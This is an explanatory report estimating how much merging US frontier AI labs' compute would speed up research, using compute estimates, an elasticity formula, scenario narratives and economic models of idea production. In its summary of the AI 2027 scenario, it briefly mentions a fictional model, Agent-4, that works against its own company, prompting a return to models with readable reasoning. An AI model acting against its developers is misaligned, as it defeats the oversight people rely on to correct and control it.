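# How much merging frontier AI labs' compute would speed up research

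## What would be merged, and what would count as a speedup?

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops the most capable AI models. The five US labs with the most compute, the processing power used to train, test and run AI models, are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). In some forecasts and policy proposals, the US government combines the compute of several labs in a merged project, a single organisation that might also take over their staff and trade secrets. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence its top recommendation (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*).

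The size of the speedup matters to anyone deciding whether a merger is a good idea. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) says the natural first expectation is that pooling compute would speed up American development, but leaves open whether the gain would outweigh losses from bureaucracy and reduced innovation. Weighing these requires a rough estimate of the gain, which in turn requires defining what would be pooled and what would speed up.

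### What a lab does with its compute

A lab uses its chips mainly for inference, final training runs and experiments. Inference means running finished models to answer customers' requests. A final training run produces a model that the lab releases. Most of the remaining compute goes to experiments, which include testing new ideas at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and training models that never reach the public. Smaller uses include the lab's in-house use of its own models and the monitoring of its systems. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for auditing what labs do with their chips, lists both as separate categories.

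Labs rarely publish how much of their research and development (R&D) compute goes to final training runs, the runs that produce their named models, so outsiders estimate it from press reports and stock-market filings. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with only 9.6% of it going to final training runs. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026, and their estimated shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. Three companies make a small sample, and each estimate has wide error bars. Still, final training runs took a small share of the spending at all three, even though OpenAI outspent the other two by a factor of more than twenty. These are shares of spending, and experiments probably make up a smaller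 share of the calculations, because chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a final run.

Labs also use much of their compute to serve customers. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to R&D and half to inference, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs. If final runs still took about a tenth of the R&D half, about 45% of OpenAI's compute went to experiments, 5% to final runs and 50% to customers. Anthropic devotes a larger share to R&D. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with most going to R&D and an estimated less than a third to serving customers.

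Part of labs' R&D compute now goes to AI systems that do research themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed regular public reporting of how labs allocate compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company's figures for one week in July put AI-driven R&D at about 12% of its R&D compute and safety work at about 6%.

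### How much compute each lab has

Epoch AI's most recent lab-by-lab estimates are for the end of 2025. They measure the compute each lab uses, not what it owns, which matters because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, while Google and Meta own enormous fleets but devote much of them to cloud customers or to recommending posts and advertisements. The unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which compares the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, on paper, with the figure for Nvidia's H100 chip, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The last two columns below are calculated from the medians.

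| Lab | H100e, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval | Share of the five | Five-lab total ÷ lab's own compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% | 3.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% | 3.9 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% | 5.1 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% | 6.2 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% | 10.0 |

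Forecasters need the compute multiple, m, which is the merged project's compute divided by the leading lab's compute before the merger. If OpenAI was the leader, merging all five labs would give an m of about 3.5. Moving one lab at a time to either end of its interval in the table, with the other four at their medians, gives values of m between 2.8 and 3.9. In some of these cases, Google DeepMind has more compute than OpenAI and becomes the leader. A merged project might also be unable to use all the compute in the table. Cloud companies run some of the labs' models for their own customers, and a lab may be unable to move those chips to research. Epoch AI thinks the treatment of this compute could change its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10–25%.

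Forecasters often state compute as a share of the world's total instead. A leader that goes from 20% of world compute to 50%, as in the merger in the AI 2027 scenario, has m = 50/20 = 2.5. Real shares at the end of 2025 were lower. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10–15%, and the five labs' combined share at probably less than half. Its reference case has about 16 million H100e in operation worldwide, which would make OpenAI's share about 11% and the five-lab pool about 38%. Merging the five labs would therefore have produced a smaller share of world compute than in the scenario, but a larger m, because the leader started with a much smaller share.

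The multiple also grows as the merger includes more compute. Berg and Ho estimate that a project combining most AI compute in the United States, whoever uses it, would have 4–5 times the compute of the largest existing project. At the upper limit, merging all the world's compute would have given OpenAI 7–10 times what it had.

These numbers will all change soon. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 came to almost $10 billion. Anthropic's spending has been growing faster than OpenAI's. SpaceXAI's parent company has begun renting data centres to Anthropic and Google. If the top one or two labs pull away from the rest, m falls, because the leader already has a larger share of the compute that would be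 merged. In a naive projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's compute grows from a fifth to about four-fifths within five years. If the two companies held equal shares, pooling all the compute on Earth would give either one a multiple of only 2.5.

### Faster than what?

A multiple of 2.5 or 3.5 describes how much one lab's compute would grow. The merger itself adds no chips, so while the leader would have 2.5 times as much compute as the day before, the industry's total would not change.

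The natural baseline is the leading lab's own pace, because forecasts of powerful AI usually track the best system in existence, and the leading lab builds it. But labs learn a lot from each other, so the leader already gets some of the benefit of its rivals' compute. Denain and Wu write that ideas spread through publications and rumours, training on the output of a rival's model, working backwards from how that model behaves, or simply finding out that something is possible. A leader that picks up half of its rivals' discoveries in this way would gain only the other half from a merger. If every idea spread at once, the labs would already be working as a single research effort, and merging them would speed up progress only by making better use of the same chips, for instance by not repeating the same experiment at several labs. In practice only some ideas spread, so the leader's multiple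 is an upper bound on how much additional research the merger would give it.

The baseline also grows over time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, a lab has 2.5 times its present compute after about eight months and 3.5 times after about eleven, without merging with anyone. The merged project should therefore be compared with the leading lab as it would have been on the same date without the merger. The project keeps its multiple only as long as it adds chips as quickly as the leader would have.

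Counting compute taken from customers would also inflate the estimated speedup from a merger. If the merged project stopped serving customers and gave every chip to research, its R&D compute would be about seven times what OpenAI devoted to R&D at the end of 2025. But a factor of two in that seven comes from turning customers away, which OpenAI could do without merging if it could bear the loss of revenue. To isolate the effect of the merger, it is best to hold the split between customers, final training runs and experiments fixed, so that experiment compute rises by the same multiple as total compute.

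### A faster pace or a single jump

One way pooled compute can help is by allowing more experiments, which may let a lab find better methods sooner and so speed up algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that gets more capability from the same compute. The research speedup is the pace of algorithmic progress after the merger divided by the pace before. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. With a speedup of 2, the merged project makes two such cuts in a year and needs only a ninth of the original compute.

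The other way is a larger final training run. By pooling their chips, several labs can train a bigger model than any of them could alone, even without new ideas. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would move the growth of training runs forward by about a year. This fits the growth rates above, since a lab that quadruples its compute annually needs twelve to fourteen months to reach 4–5 times its starting level.

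The larger run puts the project about a year ahead on model size, and that lead stays about the same afterwards. The lead from a faster pace of research keeps growing. At a speedup of 1.5, the project does eighteen months' worth of ordinary research every twelve months, so it gains another six months each year. Speedup here means this increase in pace. An impressive first model from the merged project would not be enough to show that research had sped up, because the larger run alone might have produced it.

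### From compute to speed

A short formula connects the compute multiple to the research speedup:

speedup = m^ε

The exponent ε (epsilon) is the compute elasticity, which measures how strongly the pace of research responds when only compute changes. For small changes, each 1% increase in compute makes research about ε% faster.

When ε = 1, research speeds up in proportion to compute. The leader that goes from 20% to 50% of the world's compute does research 2.5 times as fast, so it finishes a year's worth in under five months. People assume this proportional rule, often without noticing, when they treat several times the compute as several times the speed.

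When ε = 0.5, the speedup is the square root of the compute multiple. The same leader goes about 1.6 times as fast and does a year's work in seven to eight months. It would need four times the compute to double its pace.

When ε = 0, extra compute doesn't speed up research, and the merger brings only a one-off gain from a larger training run.

For the five-lab pool of late 2025, with m at 3.5, the corresponding speedups are 3.5, 1.9 and 1. With ε at 0.5, the full range of m from 2.8 to 3.9 gives speedups between 1.7 and 2.0. With m at 3.5, varying ε from 0.3 to 0.7 gives speedups between 1.5 and 2.4. Better chip counts would narrow the estimate a little, but most of the disagreement is about ε.

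The formula simplifies by holding the number of researchers constant, whereas a real merger might combine several labs' staff. It also uses the same exponent for every size of merger, although the first doubling of compute may well speed up research more than the third.

There are three main reasons to expect ε to be below 1. Teams working at the same time repeat some of each other's work, so twice as many experiments yield less than twice as many discoveries. Some trials can't be designed until a lab sees the result of an earlier one, and running more chips in parallel does not shorten that wait. Skilled researchers are also scarce, so beyond some point a lab has more chips than its people can use well.

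## How do scenario narratives reason about a merger?

A scenario narrative tells the future as a dated story, so readers can check whether each event leads plausibly to the next. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which the US government merges the country's leading AI companies, and it gives figures for their compute. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they call much of the result guesswork. Their merger figures are therefore careful guesses, not the output of a model of mergers.

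The story follows two invented companies, OpenBrain, the American leader, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. In October 2027, a committee of company and government officials must decide what to do about Agent-4, an OpenBrain model that seems to be working against the company. The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, it goes back to weaker models whose reasoning its staff can read. The merger happens only in the slowdown ending.

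### Who gets whose chips

The idea first comes up in August 2027, before the endings split, when the White House draws up a plan in case China threatens America's lead. The government could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, to take trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute would rise from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in a note that the transfer would be a political and legal nightmare if the companies' chief executives resisted.

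In the slowdown ending, the government goes ahead with the merger in November. OpenBrain has just spent a month training Safer-1, a less capable replacement for Agent-4. Agent-4 could make AI research 70 times as fast, while Safer-1 makes it only 20 times as fast. To protect the lead, the President negotiates with the other companies, then uses the Act to shut down the five largest trailing projects and have them sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. According to the scenario's notes, this goes smoothly because the companies' leaders accept token payments and don't sue, and in return they and much of their staff join OpenBrain. American companies hold about 70% of the world's AI compute in the story, but OpenBrain's share stops at 50% because the rest sits in small clusters, runs critical applications or is too hard to secure.

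The merger gives OpenBrain 2.5 times as much compute, along with extra staff, but AI 2027 never states how much faster OpenBrain's research goes as a result. It does give a "5x advantage in compute", but that compares OpenBrain with DeepCent after the merger. OpenBrain already had twice DeepCent's compute, and the merger multiplied that advantage by 2.5.

China carries out its own merger earlier in the story. In mid-2026, its government begins to nationalise AI research, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. At first the companies share only ideas, because they are busy finishing their own work. By the end of 2026 they share models and divide up tasks. One site could train a new model, for example, while another runs experiments. By August 2027 DeepCent uses almost all of China's AI compute. The authors call this centralisation China's only advantage,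 but they don't estimate how much it speeds up research. China still falls behind on algorithms, and it narrows the gap by stealing an OpenBrain model, Agent-2.

### Half the compute, half the pace

Kokotajlo and colleagues give no speedup for either merger, but their scenario shows how they think research speed depends on compute. In August 2027, DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and moves at half its pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". Applying the same reasoning to the American merger would imply that 2.5 times the chips gives 2.5 times the speed.

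The word "mainly" allows for a smaller effect, though, because DeepCent has other handicaps. Its chips are worse on average and of mixed types, although by spring 2027 it uses them almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs. More importantly, its researchers work with the stolen Agent-2, while OpenBrain's have the newer Agent-3. If such handicaps explain part of the gap, the missing compute explains less than a halving. Suppose the compute elasticity is 0.7. Half the compute then gives 62% of the pace, and the other handicaps need to cut that by only a fifth to bring DeepCent down to half. Compute would still be the main cause, as it would be at any elasticity above 0.5, so the passage is consistent with the proportional rule but doesn't require it.

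Another pair of figures from the same month makes the passage harder to interpret. DeepCent's AIs give it a progress multiplier of 10, and OpenBrain's give it 25. AI 2027 defines the AI R&D progress multiplier by comparing a company with itself, so a multiplier of 10 means that one week of research with AI achieves as much as ten weeks without it. To compare two companies, we also need each company's speed without AI. If DeepCent's unaided pace were half of OpenBrain's because it had half the compute, its actual pace would be 0.5 × 10/25, or a fifth of OpenBrain's. To reach half of OpenBrain's actual pace, DeepCent's unaided researchers would have to be 25% faster than OpenBrain's, with half the chips. The figures may describe slightly different moments, but more likely the authors never multiplied these numbers together.

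They apply the proportional rule much more plainly in an appendix on arms control. Suppose the United States and China agree to switch off their AI chips, but each secretly keeps a few running. They write that a hidden cluster with 5% of the former compute could do research only "roughly 5% as fast". Here they omit the qualifier "mainly" and apply the rule to a twentyfold change in compute.

If the hidden cluster advanced at 5% of the normal pace, three years of secret work would achieve less than two months of ordinary progress. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would advance at 22% of the normal pace, and three years would achieve eight months of progress. A government might tolerate the slower cluster but see the faster one as a reason not to sign.

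Even if the 5% figure is correct, it is weak evidence about the effect of adding chips. A lab that lost most of its compute would cancel its least promising experiments first, so it might keep more than a proportional share of its progress. But some experiments need a large cluster, and a lab left with a small one couldn't run them at all. Neither effect applies to a lab that gains compute, which instead has to find good uses for the extra chips.

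AI 2027 bases the rule on compute being the limit on AI research. By 2027, AI systems supply enormous amounts of research labour, and adding more helps less and less. In March, OpenBrain runs the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working 30 times as fast, but its algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold. By September, it has 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at research than any person and thinks about 50 times as fast. Progress is then about 50 times as fast as it would be without AI, and AI 2027 attributes this limit to a shortage of compute for experiments.

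The authors assume steeply diminishing returns to labour and, in the arms control passage, no diminishing returns to compute. These assumptions can be consistent if compute is the only scarce input once AI systems do the research. But they don't support the proportional rule for a lab where people still do much of the research.

### A fivefold advantage and a slow lead

Kokotajlo and colleagues give strong reasons to expect that compute will decide the race after the merger. They recall that brilliant human researchers could once make up for a shortage of chips, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its V3 model. By December 2027 in the story, AIs do all the research on both sides, so human talent can no longer make up for having fewer chips. China fears that America will build an insurmountable lead and considers going to war to prevent it. The events that follow are much less dramatic,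 as the table shows. Where they give no new compute figures, the table assumes that the ratio has stayed the same.

| Point in the story | OpenBrain's compute ÷ DeepCent's | State of the race |
|---|---|---|
| August 2027, before the endings split | 2 | DeepCent is two months behind |
| November 2027, race ending, no merger | 2 | DeepCent is three months behind |
| December 2027, slowdown ending, after the merger | 5 | The two are about level |
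| February 2028, slowdown ending | 5 | OpenBrain "slowly gains a lead" |
| April 2028, slowdown ending | 5 | DeepCent is close behind |

OpenBrain pulls ahead more clearly in the race ending, which has no merger, than in the slowdown ending, which has one. This comparison doesn't isolate the merger's effect, because OpenBrain keeps its best AI researcher in the race ending and uses it to build a better one, while in the slowdown ending it gives that researcher up. But the comparison shows that the quality of the AI workforce matters more to the plot than the number of chips.

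In February 2028, OpenBrain's newest model, Safer-3, has a progress multiplier of 200, and DeepCent's has 150. These multipliers measure how much each company's AI speeds up its research. They leave out most of the compute advantage, which affects how fast each company would go without AI. Treating the gap between the multipliers as the result of the merger would therefore understate the effect of compute, implying that five times as much makes research only a third faster, an elasticity of about 0.2. More compute can also raise the multiplier by helping a company build a better AI sooner, but this effect is indirect. Earlier in the story, the multiplier can move between companies without the chips. When OpenBrain's Agent-1 makes its research 50% faster, China could gain nearly as much by stealing the model.

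The gap in speed should therefore be much larger than 200 to 150, and cyberattacks widen it further. By February, American attacks and China's precautions against them slow Chinese progress by 40%, up from about 25% in December. Under the proportional rule, OpenBrain has a factor of 5 from compute, 1.33 from better AI and 1.67 from the cyberattacks, which multiply to make its research about eleven times as fast as DeepCent's. A company with that advantage seems unlikely to gain a lead only slowly.

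A lower elasticity doesn't fix the problem, because even if extra compute made no difference, the better AI and the cyberattacks alone would make OpenBrain more than twice as fast. So the slow lead is not evidence that the authors believe returns to compute are weak. They took their multipliers from a separate supplement on the speed of AI takeoff and call them "highly uncertain estimates". They don't appear to have worked out the pace of the race from the compute figures.

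Other details in the story close part of the gap. China attacks OpenBrain too, though with less effect. OpenBrain also spends more on safety, and in an appendix the authors suggest that alignment, the work of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, might take 40% of the training budget instead of 1%. Even if OpenBrain gave up 40% of all its compute, it would still have three times as much as DeepCent for other work, and its research would be nearly seven times as fast.

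DeepCent may also stay close because OpenBrain runs out of easy improvements, though the authors don't offer this explanation themselves. They do note that high multipliers can't last, because AIs soon reach limits that human researchers would have taken years to reach. At a multiplier of 200, OpenBrain would do five to ten years of ordinary research in 9 to 18 days. If it then got stuck, DeepCent could catch up even at a much slower pace. But at an eleventh of OpenBrain's speed, DeepCent would need roughly three to seven months to cover the same ground, and in the story it is close behind throughout. If this explanation is right, a higher research speed would give the merged project only a temporary lead.

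### A merger without numbers

Aschenbrenner (2024), who had worked at an AI lab, predicted a merger in *IV. The Project* but gave no figure for the compute it would pool. He expected the US government to be running a project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), perhaps through a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

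Most of his argument is about control. He thinks a private company can't keep its models safe from Chinese spies, and that chief executives should not command what could become the most powerful weapon in the world. He also thinks competing labs would find it hard to slow down for safety, even when they had a lead. Speed matters to him too, because he wants the project to beat authoritarian governments and to "use every GPU we can find". This implies that pooling chips would speed up research, but he never estimates by how much. He attributes "a decade's leaps in a year" to a hundred million AI systems automating research, not to the merger.

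Aschenbrenner expects only two or three leading developers to remain. If they were of equal size, merging them would give each one roughly two or three times the compute it had before. But the project he describes would also build a trillion-dollar cluster. A government willing to pay for that could build it for a single lab, so any speedup from the cluster would come from the spending rather than the merger.

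He also expects the government to be late and clumsy. He recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard blamed slow officials for delaying the atomic bomb project by at least a year. A similar delay would use up much of the gain from a merger, since a merged project that did research 1.5 times as fast would need two years to make up for one lost year.

### From racing to slowing down

The AI Futures Project, the team behind the OpenBrain story, published a very different scenario in *AI 2040* (2026), which is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI that is better than the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040. They do so through a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

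Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that basically nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. Before then, Congress passes some modest reforms, such as a law on AI transparency, but the race continues. A government takeover of rival labs' data centres would be important, so his description rules out an American merger before the deal. The plan doesn't need a speedup from pooled compute, since its purpose is to slow research down. Presidential candidates in the scenario debate a flowchart of policies whose first question is whether America should race through the intelligence explosion faster than China can. A merger like OpenBrain's would make sense mainly for a president who answered yes.

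The compute elasticity still matters to a president who answers no. The lower it is, the faster research can go on a small hidden cluster, and the more thoroughly each side has to search for the other's chips before it can trust the deal.

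## Why does more research done at once bring less than proportional progress?

Doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the progress. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many cars by doing everything twice. But once someone has found an idea, everyone can use it, so a second team that finds the same idea adds almost nothing. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but someone has to write the program only once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, concludes that extra research inputs speed up progress only if people can divide the research into different useful tasks, carry them out at the same time and combine the results.

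### The idea-production equation

Economists describe the pace of discovery with a short equation. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply it to AI in this form:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

- A is the level of a lab's algorithms. When A doubles, the lab gets the same capability from half the training compute.
- t is time in years, so dA/dt is how much A rises per year.
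- ∝ means "is proportional to".
- E is experiment compute.
- λ (lambda) is how strongly progress responds to the amount of research going on at the same time.
- β (beta) is how quickly further improvements get harder as A rises.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the pace of research, measured as the percentage growth rate of A, is proportional to E^λ A^(−β). With λ at 0.5, doubling experiment compute raises the pace by only 41%. If β is 1, the pace halves each time A doubles, unless the lab adds compute.

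Whitfill and colleagues credit the equation to Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Many growth models of the time predicted that economies doing more research would grow faster. Jones argued that the history of industrialised countries contradicted them, because the number of researchers had risen greatly without faster growth. A β above 0 explains this, because a country then needs more and more research just to keep growing at the same rate.

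Economists usually measure research effort in people or spending. Whitfill and colleagues use experiment compute alone because they assume compute limits AI research more than labour does, though they acknowledge that others may dispute this. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) instead applies λ to compute and labour combined, and calls a λ below 1 a "parallelization penalty". A merged project with m times the compute and m times the researchers would then speed up by a factor of m^λ, while one with m times the compute but the same researchers would speed up by less. λ is therefore an upper limit on the compute elasticity ε, and the two are equal only if compute is the sole limit on research.

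### A penalty on the first day and another later

The equation contains two kinds of diminishing returns. If λ is below 1, adding effort today makes each unit of today's effort less productive. If β is above 0, ideas get harder to find as the lab advances, regardless of how much effort it uses at once.

A low λ limits the gain from a merger immediately. On the first day, A is unchanged because the project's algorithms are no better than before, but E is m times as large, so the pace of progress rises by a factor of m^λ. The effect of β comes later. The merged project reaches the harder ideas sooner than the leading lab would have, which gradually slows it down.

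Suppose that without a merger, the leading lab's experiment compute would quadruple and its algorithms would improve threefold every year. Let m be 3.5, as in the five-lab pool of late 2025, and let λ be 0.5. For those growth rates to stay constant, β has to be about 0.63. The equation then gives the following results, each compared with the leading lab on the same date without a merger.

| Time since the merger | Research speedup | Lead gained |
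|---|---|---|
| First day | 1.9 | None |
| 1 year | 1.3 | 6 months |
| 2 years | 1.1 | 9 months |
| 3 years | 1.06 | 10 months |
| Long run | 1 | 11 months |

The merged project improves its algorithms 5.3-fold in the first year, while the leading lab alone would have improved them threefold. If the project had kept its first-day pace all year, it would have improved them nearly eightfold.

The lead stops growing at about eleven months, the time the leading lab would have needed to increase its compute 3.5 times by itself. This limit is the same for any positive λ and β. A higher λ only makes the project reach the limit sooner. With λ at 1, the project would be nine months ahead instead of six after one year. In this equation, a single increase in the compute multiple can't sustain a constant speedup, which would extend the lead every year. The result would change if better algorithms also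 supplied more research effort, as they might once AI systems do the research.

### Teams that try the same idea

A small model shows how duplication pushes λ below 1. Suppose there are K equally promising ideas, and N teams each pick one at random without knowing what the others have picked. The chance that a particular team misses a particular idea is 1 − 1/K, so the chance that every team misses it is (1 − 1/K)^N. The expected number of different ideas that the teams try is therefore

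K × [1 − (1 − 1/K)^N]

With 100 ideas and 10 teams, the teams try 9.6 different ideas on average, so they waste very little effort. With 100 ideas and 100 teams, they try only 63. The other 37 go untested because some teams work on the same idea as others.

The table shows the effect of a merger that multiplies the number of teams by 3.5. It compares teams that choose ideas at random with teams that share a list and avoid ideas other teams have taken until every idea is taken.

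| Teams, before → after | Ideas tried at random | Increase | Exponent this implies | Ideas tried with a shared list | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 35 | 9.6 → 29.7 | 3.1 times | 0.90 | 10 → 35 | 3.5 times |
| 50 → 175 | 39.5 → 82.8 | 2.1 times | 0.59 | 50 → 100 | 2 times |
| 100 → 350 | 63.4 → 97.0 | 1.5 times | 0.34 | 100 → 100 | None |

The exponent λ is close to 1 while ideas greatly outnumber teams, and it falls as the teams use up the list of ideas. Using a single λ for mergers of every size is therefore an approximation. Trammell adds the objection that today's tools limit how much research effort anyone can use at once.

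Coordination helps at every size in the table. Fifty teams with a shared list try 50 ideas instead of 39.5, which is 27% more research from the same chips. But coordination doesn't always make extra compute more valuable. A hundred coordinated teams cover the whole list, so another 250 add nothing, while another 250 uncoordinated teams would still try some of the ideas the first hundred had missed. A well-run lab that is short of ideas may therefore gain less from a merger than a badly run one. In practice, the list grows as researchers get new ideas from their results, but they have to run the experiments first.

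When more research is done at once, some of it is duplicated. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call this the "stepping on toes" effect. The duplication can be accidental, as when two researchers independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, or deliberate, as when companies race for a patent. A single lab can prevent much of the accidental kind by keeping a common record of its experiments. Rival labs don't share such a record, so a merger could also save some repeated work.

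Sharing records doesn't remove all duplication, even when AI systems do the work. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents ran studies and wrote papers in automated laboratories. Three laboratories working in parallel, each producing 40 papers, reached higher accuracy sooner than one laboratory working alone. They cost $280 in total, compared with $92 for the single laboratory, mostly because they did three times as much work. But laboratories working at the same time could also test similar ideas before seeing one another's results. The experiment is a rare direct look at parallel AI research, though three laboratories are too few to show how progress changes as the number grows.

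### The best experiments come first

λ can be well below 1 even if nobody ever repeats an experiment. Ideas are not equally promising, and a lab with limited compute runs the experiments that look best. When it gets more chips, it moves down its list to experiments that it had previously judged not worth running.

Suppose an experiment's value is inversely proportional to the square root of its rank. The fourth-best experiment is then worth half as much as the best, and the hundredth is worth a tenth as much. A lab that runs the top 100 gets 18.6 times the value of the best experiment alone. With 3.5 times the compute, it runs the top 350 and the total rises to 36.0. Running 3.5 times as many experiments therefore yields only 1.9 times the value, because the extra 250 are worth, on average, 37% as much as the first 100.

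This gives roughly the same result as a λ of 0.5, even though no experiments are duplicated. More generally, if an experiment's value is proportional to 1/rank^a, with a between 0 and 1, the total value of a long list grows roughly as the number of experiments to the power 1 − a, so a steeper fall in value means a lower λ.

How steeply the value of additional experiments falls depends partly on how well researchers can tell good ideas from bad ones in advance. If they can't tell at all, the 350th experiment is as likely to succeed as the first, and extra compute brings proportional returns until teams start to duplicate each other's work. If they judge well, their lab gets more done with the compute it has, but it gains less from a merger because it has already run most of the valuable experiments.

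A lab could spend some of its extra compute testing its best ideas on larger models instead of trying weaker ideas. This would help it find out whether an improvement that works on a small model also works on a big one. If those larger tests are worth more than the experiments further down the list, running them will give a higher return to extra compute than in the example. The example also leaves out how the ranking changes as each result alters what the lab expects from its remaining experiments. The lab can't use that information for experiments it has already started.

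### Why past progress doesn't reveal λ

The obvious way to measure λ would be to compare past growth in research effort with past progress in algorithms. Unfortunately, this comparison reveals only the ratio of λ to β. When research effort and algorithms both grow at steady rates, the equation gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of research effort

In the earlier example, compute quadruples each year while algorithms improve threefold, which makes λ/β about 0.8. Many pairs of values fit this history equally well, and they give very different predictions for a merger with m at 3.5:

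| λ | β | First-day speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.3 |

Historical growth rates can't show whether λ is low or high. Past progress could have been fast despite heavy losses from parallel work (a low λ) if ideas got harder to find only slowly. It could have been just as fast with small losses (a high λ) if ideas got harder to find quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the same difficulty for the economy as a whole.

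Economists who study AI takeoff have had little need to estimate λ and β separately. They mostly want to know whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more compute or human researchers, and in their models λ and β affect the answer only through their ratio. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this ratio the "return to research" and calculates it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of similar ratios, including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. These are not estimates of λ, and a forecaster who used 1.89 as the exponent for a merger would predict that 3.5 times the compute makes research more than ten times as fast.

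### Published values of λ

When Jones estimates β, he sets λ to 1 for convenience, though he allows for any other positive value. This gives a β of about 3 for the US economy and about 0.2 for Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. Chip density grew by a steady 35% a year from 1971, but by the end of the period sustaining that growth took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. With λ at 0.5, the same data would give values of β half as large.

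Jones and Williams avoid the problem by using separate evidence on the return to companies' research spending. They use low estimates of both the return, 30% a year, and American industry's research spending, 2.2% of output. Raising that spending by 1% would cost 0.022% of output and add 0.0066% to productivity each year. Productivity was growing by 1.25% a year, so the 1% rise in research would speed up its growth by about 0.5%, which makes λ about 0.5. Because both estimates are low, Jones and Williams treat 0.5 as a plausible lower bound.

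Other economists have found much lower values. In 1992, Kortum used patent data to estimate a similar parameter at about 0.2. Jones and Williams doubt this estimate because Kortum's model differs from theirs, and because the number of patents showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century, which makes it a questionable measure of progress. But when Sequeira and Neves combined the results of many studies in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (2020), they also found an average of around 0.2. They found some evidence of publication bias, so the published results may not be representative. Estimates tend to be higher when economists measure research by the labour it uses, and lower in samples limited to rich countries.

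One participant in online debates about AI takeoff used a value of 0.4 as roughly the harshest penalty they had heard of, and believed it came from studies of software engineering. At 0.4, fifty times as many workers amount to only about five times as much research effort. The average found by Sequeira and Neves is harsher still, and would make fifty times as many workers amount to just over twice as much effort.

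The table applies these values to the merger in AI 2027, where m is 2.5, and to the five-lab pool, where m is 3.5. The speedups are for the first day and assume either that only compute limits research or that the merger increases staff and chips by the same factor.

| λ | Source | Speedup, m = 2.5 | Speedup, m = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Sequeira and Neves, average of economic studies | 1.2 | 1.3 |
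| 0.4 | Online debate about AI takeoff | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | Jones and Williams, lower bound | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 1 | Jones, assumption | 2.5 | 3.5 |

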